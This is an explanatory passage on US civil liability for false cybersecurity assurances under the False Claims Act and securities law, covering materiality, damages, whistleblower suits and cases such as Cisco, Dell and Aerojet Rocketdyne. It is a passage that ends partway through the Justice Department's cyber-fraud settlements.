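# Liability for false cybersecurity claims: the False Claims Act, securities law and AI laboratories' self-reports

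## How US law punishes a false statement about security

In the United States, a company that overstates its cybersecurity can face civil liability under two bodies of federal law. The False Claims Act (FCA), passed during the Civil War to combat fraud by Union Army contractors, imposes liability on anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government. Federal securities law, which dates from 1933 and 1934, forbids companies to mislead investors. Whistleblowers and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, began using these laws against false statements about security only in the 2010s. Both laws now matter to AI laboratories, which sell to the government, raise money from investors and publish accounts of how they protect their models.

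Take a software supplier that tells a customer that every account on its systems has multi-factor authentication, meaning that a user must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, besides a password. In fact a third of the accounts, some administrators' among them, need only a password. If the customer is a private firm and the assurance is a term of the contract, the supplier has broken the contract, and the customer can sue for whatever the breach cost it. (If the supplier lied, state fraud law may apply too.)

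If the customer is the US Air Force, a supplier that honestly believed its assurance has still only broken a contract. But if the supplier knew about the gap and kept sending invoices, each invoice may be a false claim, provided that the gap mattered to the Air Force's decision to pay. A supplier with outside shareholders that repeats the assurance in its annual report commits securities fraud if it knows the assurance is false and a reasonable investor would care. This is true whoever its customers are, so the same assurance can lead to liability for breach of contract, false claims and securities fraud.

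### The elements of a false claim

An FCA plaintiff must prove that there was a claim for payment, that it was false, that the defendant had the required state of mind (scienter) and that the falsehood was material.

An FCA case requires a claim, meaning a request for government money. A false statement on a website violates the FCA only if it is connected to a payment, but the connection can be indirect. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *False claims*, also covers a person who causes someone else to present a false claim, or who makes a false record or statement material to one. A subcontractor can therefore be liable if it gives a false security assurance to a prime contractor that then bills the Air Force. The money need not all be federal. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Supreme Court ruled against Wisconsin Bell, a telephone company that had charged schools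 and libraries under a subsidy programme, and held that a request is a claim if the government provided "any portion" of the funds.

A claim for payment is factually false when the goods never arrive or do not work. Law360's *A Decade Later, Escobar Is Still Shaping FCA Cases* (2026) contrasts this with legal falsity, in which the government may have received the proper good or service. The claim is legally false because the contractor broke a condition attached to the payment. Most security cases involve legal falsity, because the software runs but the network behind it lacks the protections that the contract required.

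A plaintiff can show legal falsity in several ways. Under *express certification*, the contractor falsely stated that it complied with a requirement. Under *implied certification*, the contractor submitted a bill without mentioning the requirement, and the plaintiff argues that the bill implied compliance. Under *fraud in winning the contract*, or fraudulent inducement, the contractor won the work through a false statement, which makes every later invoice legally false even if each line is accurate. The Supreme Court accepted a fraudulent inducement claim in 1943, in *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess*, against electrical contractors who had rigged their bids for public works.

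The Supreme Court has somewhat weakened a common defence of suppliers accused of fraud in winning a contract, that the government got what it paid for. In a case about a contractor for Pennsylvania's transport department, described in Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the Court upheld the theory that a person can commit federal fraud by drawing a victim into a deal under materially false pretences, even without seeking to cause economic loss. This was a criminal case under the wire fraud statute, so it does not settle the point for the FCA, where the government's loss still determines most of what it can recover.

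Implied certification was the most disputed theory until *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). ("Ex rel." marks a suit that a private person brings in the government's name.) A teenager died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents then learned that the clinic had employed unlicensed and unsupervised staff, as Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016) recounts. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with codes for the kinds of therapy it had given, and the bills were accurate on their face.

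The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such bills can still be false. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026), by lawyers at WilmerHale who write mainly about the risks to companies, sets out the reasoning. Each code on the bills was a specific representation about a service, and silence about the missing licences made it one of the "misleading half-truths" that the common law of fraud has long condemned. The Court held that implied certification applies "at least" where a claim makes specific representations and the contractor's silence about a material violation makes them misleading.

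The lower courts have split over the words "at least". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires a specific representation, and Benedetto and colleagues count this as the majority rule. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, does not require one. In its leading case, a security company called Triple Canopy had billed for guards at an airbase in Iraq. The monthly invoices listed only the number of guards and their hours, and some of the guards could not meet the contract's marksmanship standard. The court let the case go forward because anyone who read the invoices would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the company had met the contract's core requirements. The difference between the circuits may matter a great deal to the supplier with the unprotected accounts. An invoice that reads "hosting services, October" looks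 much like Triple Canopy's, but in the Ninth Circuit a plaintiff would want something more definite, such as a signed statement of compliance.

### What the supplier must have known

Under the FCA, scienter means actual knowledge that a claim is false, deliberate ignorance of the truth, or reckless disregard of it. Declining to read the security team's report before signing a certification therefore does not protect an executive. The plaintiff need not prove a specific intent to defraud, but a careless mistake is not enough.

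Security requirements are often vague, but a defendant that believed its claim was false cannot use that vagueness to show that it did not act "knowingly". The Supreme Court decided this in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacies that reported their full retail prices to government programmes while selling at a discount. According to the Court's official summary, scienter refers to the defendant's "knowledge and subjective beliefs". The decision rejected a Seventh Circuit rule that had helped defendants for some years, under which a company could not have acted "knowingly" if its conduct fitted an objectively reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule, whatever it believed at the time. Suppose that "every account" could be read to exclude accounts that only software uses. If the supplier's engineers wrote to each other that those accounts counted and had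 no protection, the supplier could not defend itself with a narrower reading that its lawyers found later.

Benedetto and colleagues report that, in implied certification cases, many courts also require proof that the supplier knew the lapse mattered to the government. The supplier can therefore defend itself by showing that officials had tolerated similar lapses. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit declined to extend this requirement to express falsehoods, which makes signing a false certification riskier than submitting an invoice with no statement about compliance, at least in the states that court covers.

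### Materiality

The statute defines "material" as having a natural tendency to influence, or being capable of influencing, the payment of money. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" and said the FCA is not a tool for punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract". A requirement can be material even if the contract does not say that payment depends on it. The Court gave the example of an order for guns that does not specify that the guns must shoot. An agency also cannot make every rule material merely by calling it a condition of payment.

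Courts look at several kinds of evidence to decide whether a requirement was material. According to Covington (2026), these include whether the government consistently refuses to pay over similar violations, whether the violation was minor, and whether it "goes to the essence of the bargain". What officials did after they learned of the violation also counts, often against the plaintiff. *False Claims Act*, the law firm Manatt's account of the ruling, explains that if the government pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge of the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

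A lie that does not affect payment does not violate the FCA, as two cases discussed by Benedetto and colleagues show. In the first, a medical practice billed Medicare while its corporate registration had lapsed. The Fourth Circuit found the lapse immaterial and contrasted it with a doctor's missing licence. In the second, a military logistics contractor inflated its headcount figures, but the figures did not affect what the government paid. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim even assuming the falsehood was deliberate.

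Lawyers disagree about whether a security failure is material, partly because they disagree about the test. According to Covington, the government asks whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the violation, or whether the defendant had reason to know that the government did. The government denies that it must prove an actual refusal to pay. National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) reads *Escobar* more strictly, as requiring that the violated term be so central to the contract that the government would not have paid had it known of the violation. The two tests can favor different sides in an ordinary case. The Air Force might learn that some of its supplier's accounts lack multi-factor authentication, become alarmed and demand a repair within a month, but keep paying because it needs the software. Its alarm would be good evidence of materiality under the government's test,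 while its payments would be a serious problem for the plaintiff under the stricter one.

National Law Review leaves open whether cybersecurity terms are central enough to a contract to be material, and says the answer will depend on the service and the data involved. That seems right, since an assurance about passwords matters more from a company that stores weapon designs than from one that mows the lawns on a military base. Neither case requires a breach, because the government's theory is usually that the contractor misdescribed its security, as K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) notes. Because materiality depends so heavily on facts, judges seldom dismiss a suit on that ground before the two sides have exchanged evidence, which gives defendants a strong reason to settle.

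### Triple damages and penalties

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's damages plus a civil penalty for each false claim. Congress set the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 and tied it to inflation. Federal regulations now put it at $14,308 to $28,619 per violation (eCFR, *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015*, 2026). These 2025 amounts still apply in 2026. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep them because a government shutdown had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data needed for the annual adjustment.

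In an example with invented figures, the supplier sends the Air Force 12 monthly invoices of $100,000 each, or $1.2 million in all. The court finds that, because its accounts were unprotected, the service was worth $200,000 less than the one the Air Force had ordered.

- Triple damages: 3 × $200,000 = $600,000
- Penalties: 12 × $14,308 = $171,696 at the least, and 12 × $28,619 = $343,428 at the most
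- Total: between $771,696 and $943,428

The $200,000 loss matters most here, and it is the hardest figure to establish in a security case because it depends on how much less a password-only account is worth than a protected one if no one ever broke in. A defendant will argue for a loss near zero, which would leave only the penalties. The government may argue that insecure software was worth nothing to it, so its loss was the whole $1.2 million, which would bring the total to between $3.77 million and $3.94 million.

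Penalties grow with the number of claims, regardless of size, so they most heavily affect businesses that send many small bills. In 2025, a jury found that Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had caused over $135 million in damages by dispensing drugs without valid prescriptions. According to Steptoe, trebling raised the damages to more than $400 million, and the court then added penalties, which it had limited to $542 million. For a defence contractor that sends one large invoice a month, trebling is a much greater risk than the penalties.

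Under the U.S. Code (2020), a court may reduce the damages multiple from three to as little as two if the defendant reports its violation promptly. The defendant must give investigators everything it knows within 30 days of first learning of the violation, and then cooperate fully. It must also come forward before any legal action over the violation has begun, and without knowing of an investigation.

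### How a whistleblower's suit proceeds

Either the Justice Department or a private person, called the relator, can bring an FCA case. A relator's case is called a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. Section 3730 of title 31 of the US Code sets out the procedure for these suits. The relator is often an employee who has seen that the company's systems fall short of its assurances. Contractors call relators "bounty hunters", according to Mann in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*.

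The relator files a complaint in federal court under seal, which hides it from the public and the defendant, and gives the Justice Department a copy with a written account of substantially all the evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, while the department investigates and can demand documents and testimony. The department usually asks the court for extensions, so a case can remain secret for years while the relator still works at the company.

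The department then decides whether to intervene. If it does, it takes over primary responsibility for the case, and the relator remains a party. If it declines, the relator may continue alone at their own expense. The department can also ask the court to dismiss the suit, even if the relator objects.

The government keeps the money recovered in the case, minus the relator's share, which is 15 to 25 percent if the government intervened and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. The share is larger without intervention because the relator takes on more risk. On the lowest total in the worked example, $771,696, the relator would receive about $116,000 to $193,000 with intervention and about $193,000 to $232,000 without it. A relator who planned the fraud can receive less, and one convicted for taking part in it receives nothing.

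According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, the court must dismiss a whistleblower's suit if the same allegations are already public, unless the whistleblower was their original source. An outsider who reads about a company's poor security in the newspaper will therefore rarely have a case. Employees, contractors and agents are protected from retaliation. A company that punishes one of them for lawful steps towards a suit may have to reinstate that person and pay double the lost wages with interest, plus special damages and legal fees. They have three years to claim.

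Private whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 FCA suits on the government's behalf in the 2025 fiscal year, according to K&L Gates. Whistleblower suits accounted for $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, according to Steptoe. Most of the money came from health care cases. Courts are now considering whether the Constitution allows private people to sue for the government.

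### When investors are deceived

Liability under securities law depends on what a company told investors rather than on a false invoice. Different provisions apply to different documents and plaintiffs.

*Rule 10b-5*, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, is the broadest. It forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, as well as omissions that make a statement misleading. Saying nothing is generally not a violation. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. The statement need not appear in a formal filing, and one on a web page for customers can be enough if investors read it too. The rule protects buyers of a private company's shares as well as those who trade on an exchange.

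The SEC and private investors can both sue under Rule 10b-5, and both must prove scienter, which in securities law means an intent to deceive or, according to the appeals courts, a high degree of recklessness. Investors must also prove that they bought or sold the security, relied on the statement (courts often presume this where the shares trade on an efficient market) and lost money because of the falsehood. Customers and employees who have not traded the security therefore cannot sue under the rule.

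*Section 17(a)* of the Securities Act of 1933 covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities, so it applies to a company raising money but not to someone who only buys. The SEC enforces it, and most courts allow no private suit. Since *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the SEC has had to prove only negligence under two of the section's three parts, including the one on obtaining money by untrue statements. An executive who honestly but carelessly repeats the multi-factor claim to buyers of new shares could therefore be liable under Section 17(a) but not under Rule 10b-5.

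*Section 11* of the same act is the strictest. It applies only to the registration statement, the document that a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. If it contains a material error or a misleading omission on the day it takes effect, people who bought shares issued under it can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or was even careless. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The company cannot use that defense, but it can reduce what it owes by proving that the share price fell for some other reason. Damages are based on investors' losses, which can be very large in a large offering, and are not trebled.

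All three provisions require materiality, but the test differs from the FCA's because the audience is investors rather than the government. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it important in light of the other information available. A gap in password protection could be vital to the Air Force but trivial to shareholders if the contract brings in 1% of the company's revenue. If the company sells security software, a gap could instead be trivial to the Air Force but vital to shareholders.

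Courts dismiss claims over puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, such as "We take security seriously." "Every account has multi-factor authentication", by contrast, is a factual claim that an engineer can check. Phrases such as "industry-leading protection" or "we follow best practices" fall between the two, and judges read them in context. A phrase that means little by itself can become actionable next to a list of specific controls. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Section 11 case, an opinion such as "we believe our security is adequate" is actionable if the speaker did not believe it, or if the company left out facts about the basis for the opinion that make it misleading. These rules give a cautious company a reason to be vague, because less specific statements are safer to publish.

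### The security terms in defence contracts

Companies that sell to the Defense Department have much less room to be vague about their security. A standard contract clause from the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to protect it as set out in NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version that the department has used for scoring contains 110 requirements. One requires multi-factor authentication for administrators' accounts and for anyone who logs in over a network, so the supplier in the example would breach it. Contractors must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours and pass the clause's terms on to subcontractors that handle the same information. Two companion clauses require contractors to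 report a self-assessment score between -203 and 110, according to National Law Review. A plaintiff who wants to prove that a contractor misdescribed its security can therefore check the contractor's network against each requirement.

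## 2011 to 2022: the first whistleblower cases

In 2011 James Glenn, who worked in Europe for a Cisco distributor, filed a qui tam suit against Cisco, the network equipment maker. Cisco had sold video surveillance software to federal, state and local agencies, and Glenn alleged that the company knew the software was insecure. According to his law firm, Constantine Cannon (2019), the flaws exposed government systems to intruders who could have manipulated vital information.

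Glenn also claimed that the software was worth nothing to the government. Agencies had bought it to improve their security, and he said it often weakened the security systems they already had. If a court had accepted this claim, Cisco would have owed three times the full purchase price.

Cisco settled for $8.6 million before any court decided the point. The case became public on 31 July 2019, eight years after Glenn filed it, and Reuters (2019) described the settlement as the first payout in an FCA case over a failure to meet cybersecurity standards. Glenn also sued under the false claims laws of 15 states and the District of Columbia, so 70 percent of the money went to state and local governments. The federal share was about $2.6 million before Glenn's award. He received 20 percent of the total, or about $1.7 million.

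The software came from Broadware, a company Cisco bought in 2007. Mark Chandler, Cisco's chief legal officer, called the settlement in effect "a partial refund" and wrote that "times and expectations have changed", according to CRN's *Cisco Settles Video Surveillance Software Vulnerability Lawsuit For $8.6M*. Cisco would have violated the FCA only if it knew at the time of the sales that the software was unacceptable. If standards rose only afterwards, it may not have known, and the settlement did not resolve that question either.

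### The suit against Dell

Phillip Adams, a computer hardware expert, brought a similar suit against Dell in April 2015. The Justice Department declined to intervene, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later dismissed the suit at the pleading stage, when a judge looks only at whether the complaint describes a violation (*Adams v. Dell Computer Corporation et al*, 2020).

Adams had studied computers that Dell sold to federal agencies for hundreds of millions of dollars. Their control chips still contained functions for obsolete equipment, such as a controller for floppy disk drives that the machines no longer had. Adams argued that an attacker could use these functions to lock the government out of its computers, and that an ordinary user might do the same by accident. He called the defect a "Hardware Trojan".

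Judge Thomas Hogan assumed, as he had to at that stage, that the defect existed, and he agreed that it could make Dell's warranty of defect-free computers false. But Adams had also accused Dell of making false statements to get paid, and he did not identify any statement by the Dell companies he was suing.

Adams based his materiality argument on federal policies that require agencies to keep their systems secure, but he did not allege that Dell's contracts bound it to those policies. Even if they had, Hogan wrote, Dell could have complied by selling a computer with a flaw and then helping to fix it, because the policies call for agencies to limit vulnerabilities and repair those they find.

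Adams damaged his own argument that Dell knew about the defect by writing that he had found it "against all odds", with "unique methods and tools". Hogan saw no explanation of why Dell's employees must have known about something so hard to find. Some of Dell's engineers might have known about the leftover functions, but Adams gave no reason to think they knew that the functions broke a contract term that mattered to the government.

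The D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind Hogan's court, does not let a plaintiff prove scienter by combining what different employees knew. The plaintiff must show that particular employees knew the truth, or that the company acted recklessly. Adams alleged that Dell had deliberately kept its engineers apart from its sales staff so that the sales staff would not learn of technical faults. Hogan found this implausible because companies commonly separate the two. His reasoning makes it harder for whistleblowers to win cases against large companies, where the engineer who knows about a security gap is seldom the person who signs the contract.

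In March 2022 Hogan refused to let Adams file a new complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Whistleblower Unable to Revive Hardware Vulnerability Suit* (2022), the proposed version still contained no statement by Dell, and Hogan thought allowing it would be "futile".

### Brian Markus at Aerojet Rocketdyne

Brian Markus had much better evidence than Adams had of what a company knew and what it told the government. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes propulsion systems for missiles and spacecraft, hired him in June 2014 as its senior director of cybersecurity, compliance and controls. Its main customers were the Defense Department and NASA, and it had written to both about the state of its network.

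The Defense Department had introduced its cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, in November 2013. That version used about 60 security controls that the department had chosen from a federal catalogue of 263 (documents in the case give the number as 59, 60 or 61). It did not yet use NIST SP 800-171. A contractor that lacked one of the chosen controls could write to officials to explain why the control did not apply, or what it was doing instead. NASA's clause contained no such allowance.

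*Memorandum & Order Re* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, sets out Markus's allegations. When he joined Aerojet, he found that its systems did not meet the minimum requirements for Defense Department and NASA contracts. Aerojet, he said, knew this from an outside audit and repeatedly misled officials about it. In July 2015 he refused to sign documents stating that the company now complied. He contacted its ethics hotline and filed an internal report. Aerojet fired him on 14 September 2015, and he sued 45 days later.

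The Justice Department took more than two and a half years to decide whether to intervene. It declined in June 2018, and Markus continued the case without it. He had also brought claims over his dismissal, including one under the FCA's anti-retaliation provision. Because he had signed an arbitration agreement with Aerojet, he did not oppose sending those claims to arbitration. The court refused to pause the fraud claims during the arbitration. It dismissed a conspiracy claim because a company cannot conspire with its own subsidiary or employees.

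Judge William Shubb ruled twice on the rest, and both times he allowed the main claim, fraud in winning the contracts, to go ahead. In May 2019 he had to assume that Markus's allegations were true, and considered whether Aerojet's alleged falsehoods could have been material. In February 2022 he considered whether the evidence left anything for a jury to decide. He did not find in either ruling that Aerojet had defrauded anyone, and other courts do not have to follow the rulings.

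On 20 October 2021, between the two rulings, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief that gives a court the government's view of a case it has not joined. Two weeks earlier, the department had announced its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to pursue cases of this kind. The brief supports Markus on nearly every point, which is unsurprising because the government would receive most of any money he won.

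### Telling the government part of the truth

Aerojet's main defence was that it had told the government about its shortcomings. It had sent several agencies a table showing whether it met each control, and it had discussed the gaps with officials in meetings and calls. One witness testified that she had understood from a letter that Aerojet was not in compliance. Some officials were working with the company on a waiver. Under *Escobar*, such knowledge could count heavily against Markus if the government had paid anyway.

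In 2019 Shubb answered that a partial disclosure can itself be a misleading half-truth. Markus alleged that Aerojet had overstated its security equipment, controls and firewalls in a letter of 18 September 2014. A Defense Department official who relied on that letter had told a contracting officer that it should be "a relatively simple matter" for the company to comply. The official added that the department could not waive the requirements, even for an urgent contract. Aerojet could win the contract, but it could not store or process controlled technical information until it complied in full. Shubb concluded that the government cared how close Aerojet was to compliance, so a letter that overstated its compliance could have affected the government's decision.

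*Memorandum and Order Re* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, provides evidence of how large the understatement was. A 2014 audit found that Aerojet met only 5 of the 59 controls, and its staff acknowledged that figure in internal emails. But the table that Aerojet sent to the Army that September, and to other agencies, listed 10 controls as "in place and compliant". Aerojet did not explain the difference to the court.

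Aerojet's 2014 letter to the Air Force was further from the truth. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States’ Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants’ Summary Judgment Motion* (2021) quotes the company's assurance that it was "compliant with the majority of the clause's requirements". Aerojet also indicated that it met every control at least in part. Auditors from Emagined Security had found that it partly met 35 controls and did not meet 19 at all.

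The court found no evidence that the agencies had seen the audit results. One auditing firm had broken into Aerojet's network within four hours and recommended immediate action. Aerojet replied that the auditors had not said the weaknesses they found violated the Defense Department or NASA clauses. Judge Shubb thought a jury could disagree, because the Defense Department's clause also required "adequate security" in general, and officials who knew about the break-in might not have called Aerojet's security adequate.

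Markus also accused Aerojet of hiding earlier breaches. An outside firm had reported in September 2013 on four incidents in which "huge quantities of data" had left the Rocketdyne network. Aerojet answered that the attack took place before its merger with Rocketdyne, when it did not control the important systems. But the two companies later joined their networks, and Shubb saw no evidence that anyone had followed the firm's recommendations or told the agencies about the breaches.

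Shubb therefore refused to rule for either side on whether Aerojet had deceived the government. Aerojet had clearly made some disclosures, but nobody had kept a record of what its staff said in the meetings and calls. He also left Aerojet's state of mind to the jury, because there was evidence that the company knew the requirements, knew it didn't meet them and gave agencies information that contradicted the information it had.

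A jury might well have sided with Aerojet about the table. An Army official who read that only 10 of 59 controls were in place already knew that the company had most of the work still to do, and the true figure of five might not have changed anything. The letter to the Air Force is much harder to defend, because an official who believed it would have thought that most of the work was done. Aerojet would have had a far stronger defence if it had sent its customers the audit.

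### Why the government kept buying

Aerojet argued that the Defense Department and NASA could not have cared much about the violations, because they continued to award it contracts after Markus had sued. Shubb replied that the falsehoods had to be material when the government signed or paid under the contracts in the case, and that the later contracts might have been based on different facts.

The Justice Department added that a whistleblower's complaint contains only allegations. Hundreds of whistleblowers accuse contractors every year, and the government cannot stop doing business with every accused contractor while it investigates. Even an agency that is certain of a violation may have good reasons to keep paying. The department cited a case in which the court gave continued payment less weight because American troops in a war zone needed the supplies. Officials who need a missile engine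 may be in a similar position.

Judge Hogan had been more receptive to this defence in the Dell case. Agencies kept buying Dell's computers after Adams told federal prosecutors about the defect, and Hogan considered this "at least some evidence" that the defect was immaterial. He did not assume, however, that every agency knew what the prosecutors knew. The Justice Department's view seems closer to how large organisations work. A lawyer in one department who reads a sealed complaint does not order the computers, and may not be free to tell the official who does.

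Aerojet also pointed out that the Justice Department had declined to join the suit. Shubb gave this no weight, noting that the government had also declined to intervene in *Escobar* and the Supreme Court had not counted that against the family. The department may stay out of a case because it lacks staff or trusts the relator's lawyer. If its absence were evidence of immateriality, relators would also find it harder to use their right to continue alone.

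Aerojet also argued that the whole defence industry fell short and that the Defense Department had never expected full compliance. It collected disclosures from dozens of other contractors who had admitted that they did not comply. This was a serious point, because under *Escobar* regular payment despite known violations is strong evidence that the violations were immaterial. But Shubb held in 2019 that the extent of a company's compliance could matter even if nobody expected perfection. Aerojet had not shown that the government had paid any company it knew to be equally far from compliance.

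Aerojet's evidence had not filled this gap by 2022. The Justice Department noted that the disclosures contained little about how serious the other contractors' violations were or how long they had lasted. Aerojet had not shown whether those companies sold comparable goods or whether the government had paid them in full. Shubb declined to speculate about any of this. His approach is hard for defendants to satisfy, because a contractor rarely knows much about its competitors' networks, and the government holds most of the records.

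The Defense Department also changed its rules in 2015. In August it added controls and began requiring written approval for any alternative before it awarded a contract. In December it gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. Aerojet argued that the department had "abandoned" the 2013 controls because they were unworkable, and cited an official who had supposedly called them "not possible" to implement. According to the Justice Department, the official was talking about all 263 controls in the federal catalogue and explaining why the Defense Department had chosen only 61. It also argued that a later amendment could not excuse an earlier falsehood, since otherwise a company could lie about complying with a rule and escape liability whenever the government revised it.

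Markus still had to prove that the falsehoods caused the government to contract with Aerojet, which Aerojet called a "heavy burden". The Justice Department thought he only had to show that the government would not have signed the contracts, or not on the same terms, if it had known the truth. Shubb applied a similar test in 2022 and left the question to the jury, which could have found that agencies might have refused the contracts or offered a different price if they had known all the facts.

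### What insecure rocket engines are worth

Aerojet argued that its security could not be central to the bargain, because the government had hired it to work on rocket engines and missile defence. Shubb rejected this argument in 2019. According to Markus, the contracts required Aerojet to have certain protections before it could handle sensitive technical information. Without them, it could not handle engine designs, for example, and so might be unable to do some of the work.

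He also distinguished the case from an earlier suit against Raytheon, another defence contractor. The relator in that suit had pointed only to general violations of contract terms that the government had labelled mandatory, which is not enough under *Escobar*, whereas Markus had identified specific misrepresentations. In 2022 Shubb added that the clauses were express terms of Aerojet's contracts, and that the government could not protect its information without fully knowing whether its contractors complied.

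The parties disagreed about the purpose of the contracts again when they argued over damages. Aerojet said the government had lost nothing because it had received working engines. The Justice Department answered that the agencies had paid for both the engines and the safe storage of their technical data, so if Aerojet failed to store the data safely, the government did not receive everything it had paid for, even if nobody stole the data.

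Courts had allowed claims for this kind of loss before. The Justice Department cited cases involving a beef supplier that had broken a promise to treat cattle humanely, a company that had sold the Army brake shoes without the required testing, and a Postal Service sports sponsorship agreement that banned doping. In each case the government had received the main thing it paid for, but it lacked a quality the contract promised.

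These cases support the principle, but they do not show how to value secure data storage within a contract for rocket engines. The usual measure is the difference in value between what the government was promised and what it received, and the Justice Department did not suggest a figure. The Department also had to address a contrary case, in which a jury found that plastic pipe did not meet industry standards but the court decided that the plaintiffs had not proved any damages. A relator can therefore prove that a company lied without proving a loss.

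Markus tried to avoid the problem by claiming the full amount of the invoices that the government had paid under the contracts, about $6.35 billion. He asked the court to set damages at three times that total, $19,044,039,117. He argued, as Glenn had about Cisco's software, that the government had received nothing of value. Aerojet asked the court to rule that there were no damages at all.

Shubb refused both requests. He found that the evidence supported neither the claim that the engines were worthless nor the claim that the government had received full value. The jury would have to choose a number between zero and $19 billion.

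### The trial and the settlement

The February 2022 ruling reduced Markus's case from 18 contracts to seven. Shubb excluded six because Aerojet had won them after the suit began, and another five because Markus had not produced evidence that they contained the cybersecurity clauses. The $19 billion claim would presumably have shrunk as well. Markus also lost his separate claim that Aerojet had falsely certified its compliance when it asked for payment. His only example was a NASA contract invoice from April 2016, six months after he had sued.

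Markus lost the certification claim, but he could still seek damages on all the invoices under the seven remaining contracts, because his claim that Aerojet had won the contracts by fraud did not depend on the contents of any invoice. He would have to prove that Aerojet's letters and tables had deceived the agencies.

The trial began on 26 April 2022. National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement* describes it as the first of its kind. Bloomberg Law's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Fraud Trial to Begin in April* (2022) reported that Shubb expected it to last about 15 days, but the parties settled on the second day. The Justice Department announced the settlement that July in *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act*. Markus received $2.61 million of the $9 million, or 29 percent, which is close to the maximum for a relator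 who continues without the government.

The settlement was worth about 14 cents for every $100 in the invoices on which Markus had based his claim. Both sides had strong reasons to accept it. Aerojet faced a small chance of a ruinous verdict, and Markus could have convinced the jury that the company lied and still recovered very little. Aerojet settled without a finding of liability, and the jury never decided what the missing security was worth.

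## 2021 to 2024: the Justice Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

On 6 October 2021, while Markus's suit against Aerojet was still in court, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that the Justice Department would use the FCA against contractors and grant recipients that misled the government about their cybersecurity. According to the Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, the programme covers three kinds of conduct:

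- knowingly providing deficient cybersecurity products or services
- knowingly misrepresenting cybersecurity practices or protocols
- knowingly violating obligations to monitor and report incidents and breaches

The Initiative did not change the law, so the department still had to prove every element of a false claim. It created no new risk for a company that took no federal money, directly or through someone else.

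The department began putting more effort into these cases. In a speech soon afterwards, *Acting Assistant Attorney General Brian M. Boynton Delivers Remarks*, Boynton, the head of the department's Civil Division, said that its Fraud Section had received more resources and set up a way to report cyber fraud. It had also recruited inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to share information and refer cases. He expected whistleblowers to play a significant part.

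The Initiative came out of a cyber threat review that Monaco ordered in May 2021. In December 2020, investigators had discovered that Russian intelligence had entered several federal agencies through software from a supplier, SolarWinds. MeriTalk's *DoJ Launches Fed Contractor Cyber Disclosure, Cryptocurrency Pushes* reports that the review was still under way in October 2021, but that Monaco was "not waiting for the conclusion".

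Monaco's main complaint was that companies hid breaches "under the mistaken belief that it is less risky" than reporting them. At the time, no general federal law required companies to report breaches to the government, so agencies often had to rely on the terms of their contracts. Boynton said false assurances also warranted action because they could leave government systems exposed without officials knowing it.

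### Medical records and a children's website

The first settlement under the Initiative came five months later, in March 2022, and resolved two whistleblower suits from 2017 and 2019. Comprehensive Health Services, a Florida company, provided medical care at American government facilities in Iraq and Afghanistan. The State Department paid it to keep patients' records, including those of soldiers and diplomats, on a secure electronic system. According to the Department of Justice's *Contractor Pays $930,000 to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, employees who scanned records for the system left copies of some on an internal network drive that non-clinical staff could open, and the company did not do enough to fix this after staff raised concerns.

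The company had billed $485,866 for the records system, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). This gave the government a price for the secure storage it had ordered, which it never had in the Aerojet case. But the $930,000 settlement also covered an allegation that the company had given patients unapproved drugs, for which it had billed another $141,829, and the agreement does not divide the payment between the two. The four relators received a total of $172,050, and the company paid their lawyers $531,691 on top of the settlement.

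Jelly Bean Communications Design, which settled in March 2023, was a much smaller business. In October 2013 it had agreed to build and host a website on which Florida parents applied for children's health insurance, and to protect their information as the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires. The Department of Justice's *Jelly Bean Communications Design and its Manager Settle False Claims Act Liability* alleges that the company left some of its software without updates from November 2013. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers had got into more than 500,000 applications. A report to federal health officials, cited in Dissent (2023), gave the number of people affected as 3.5 million.

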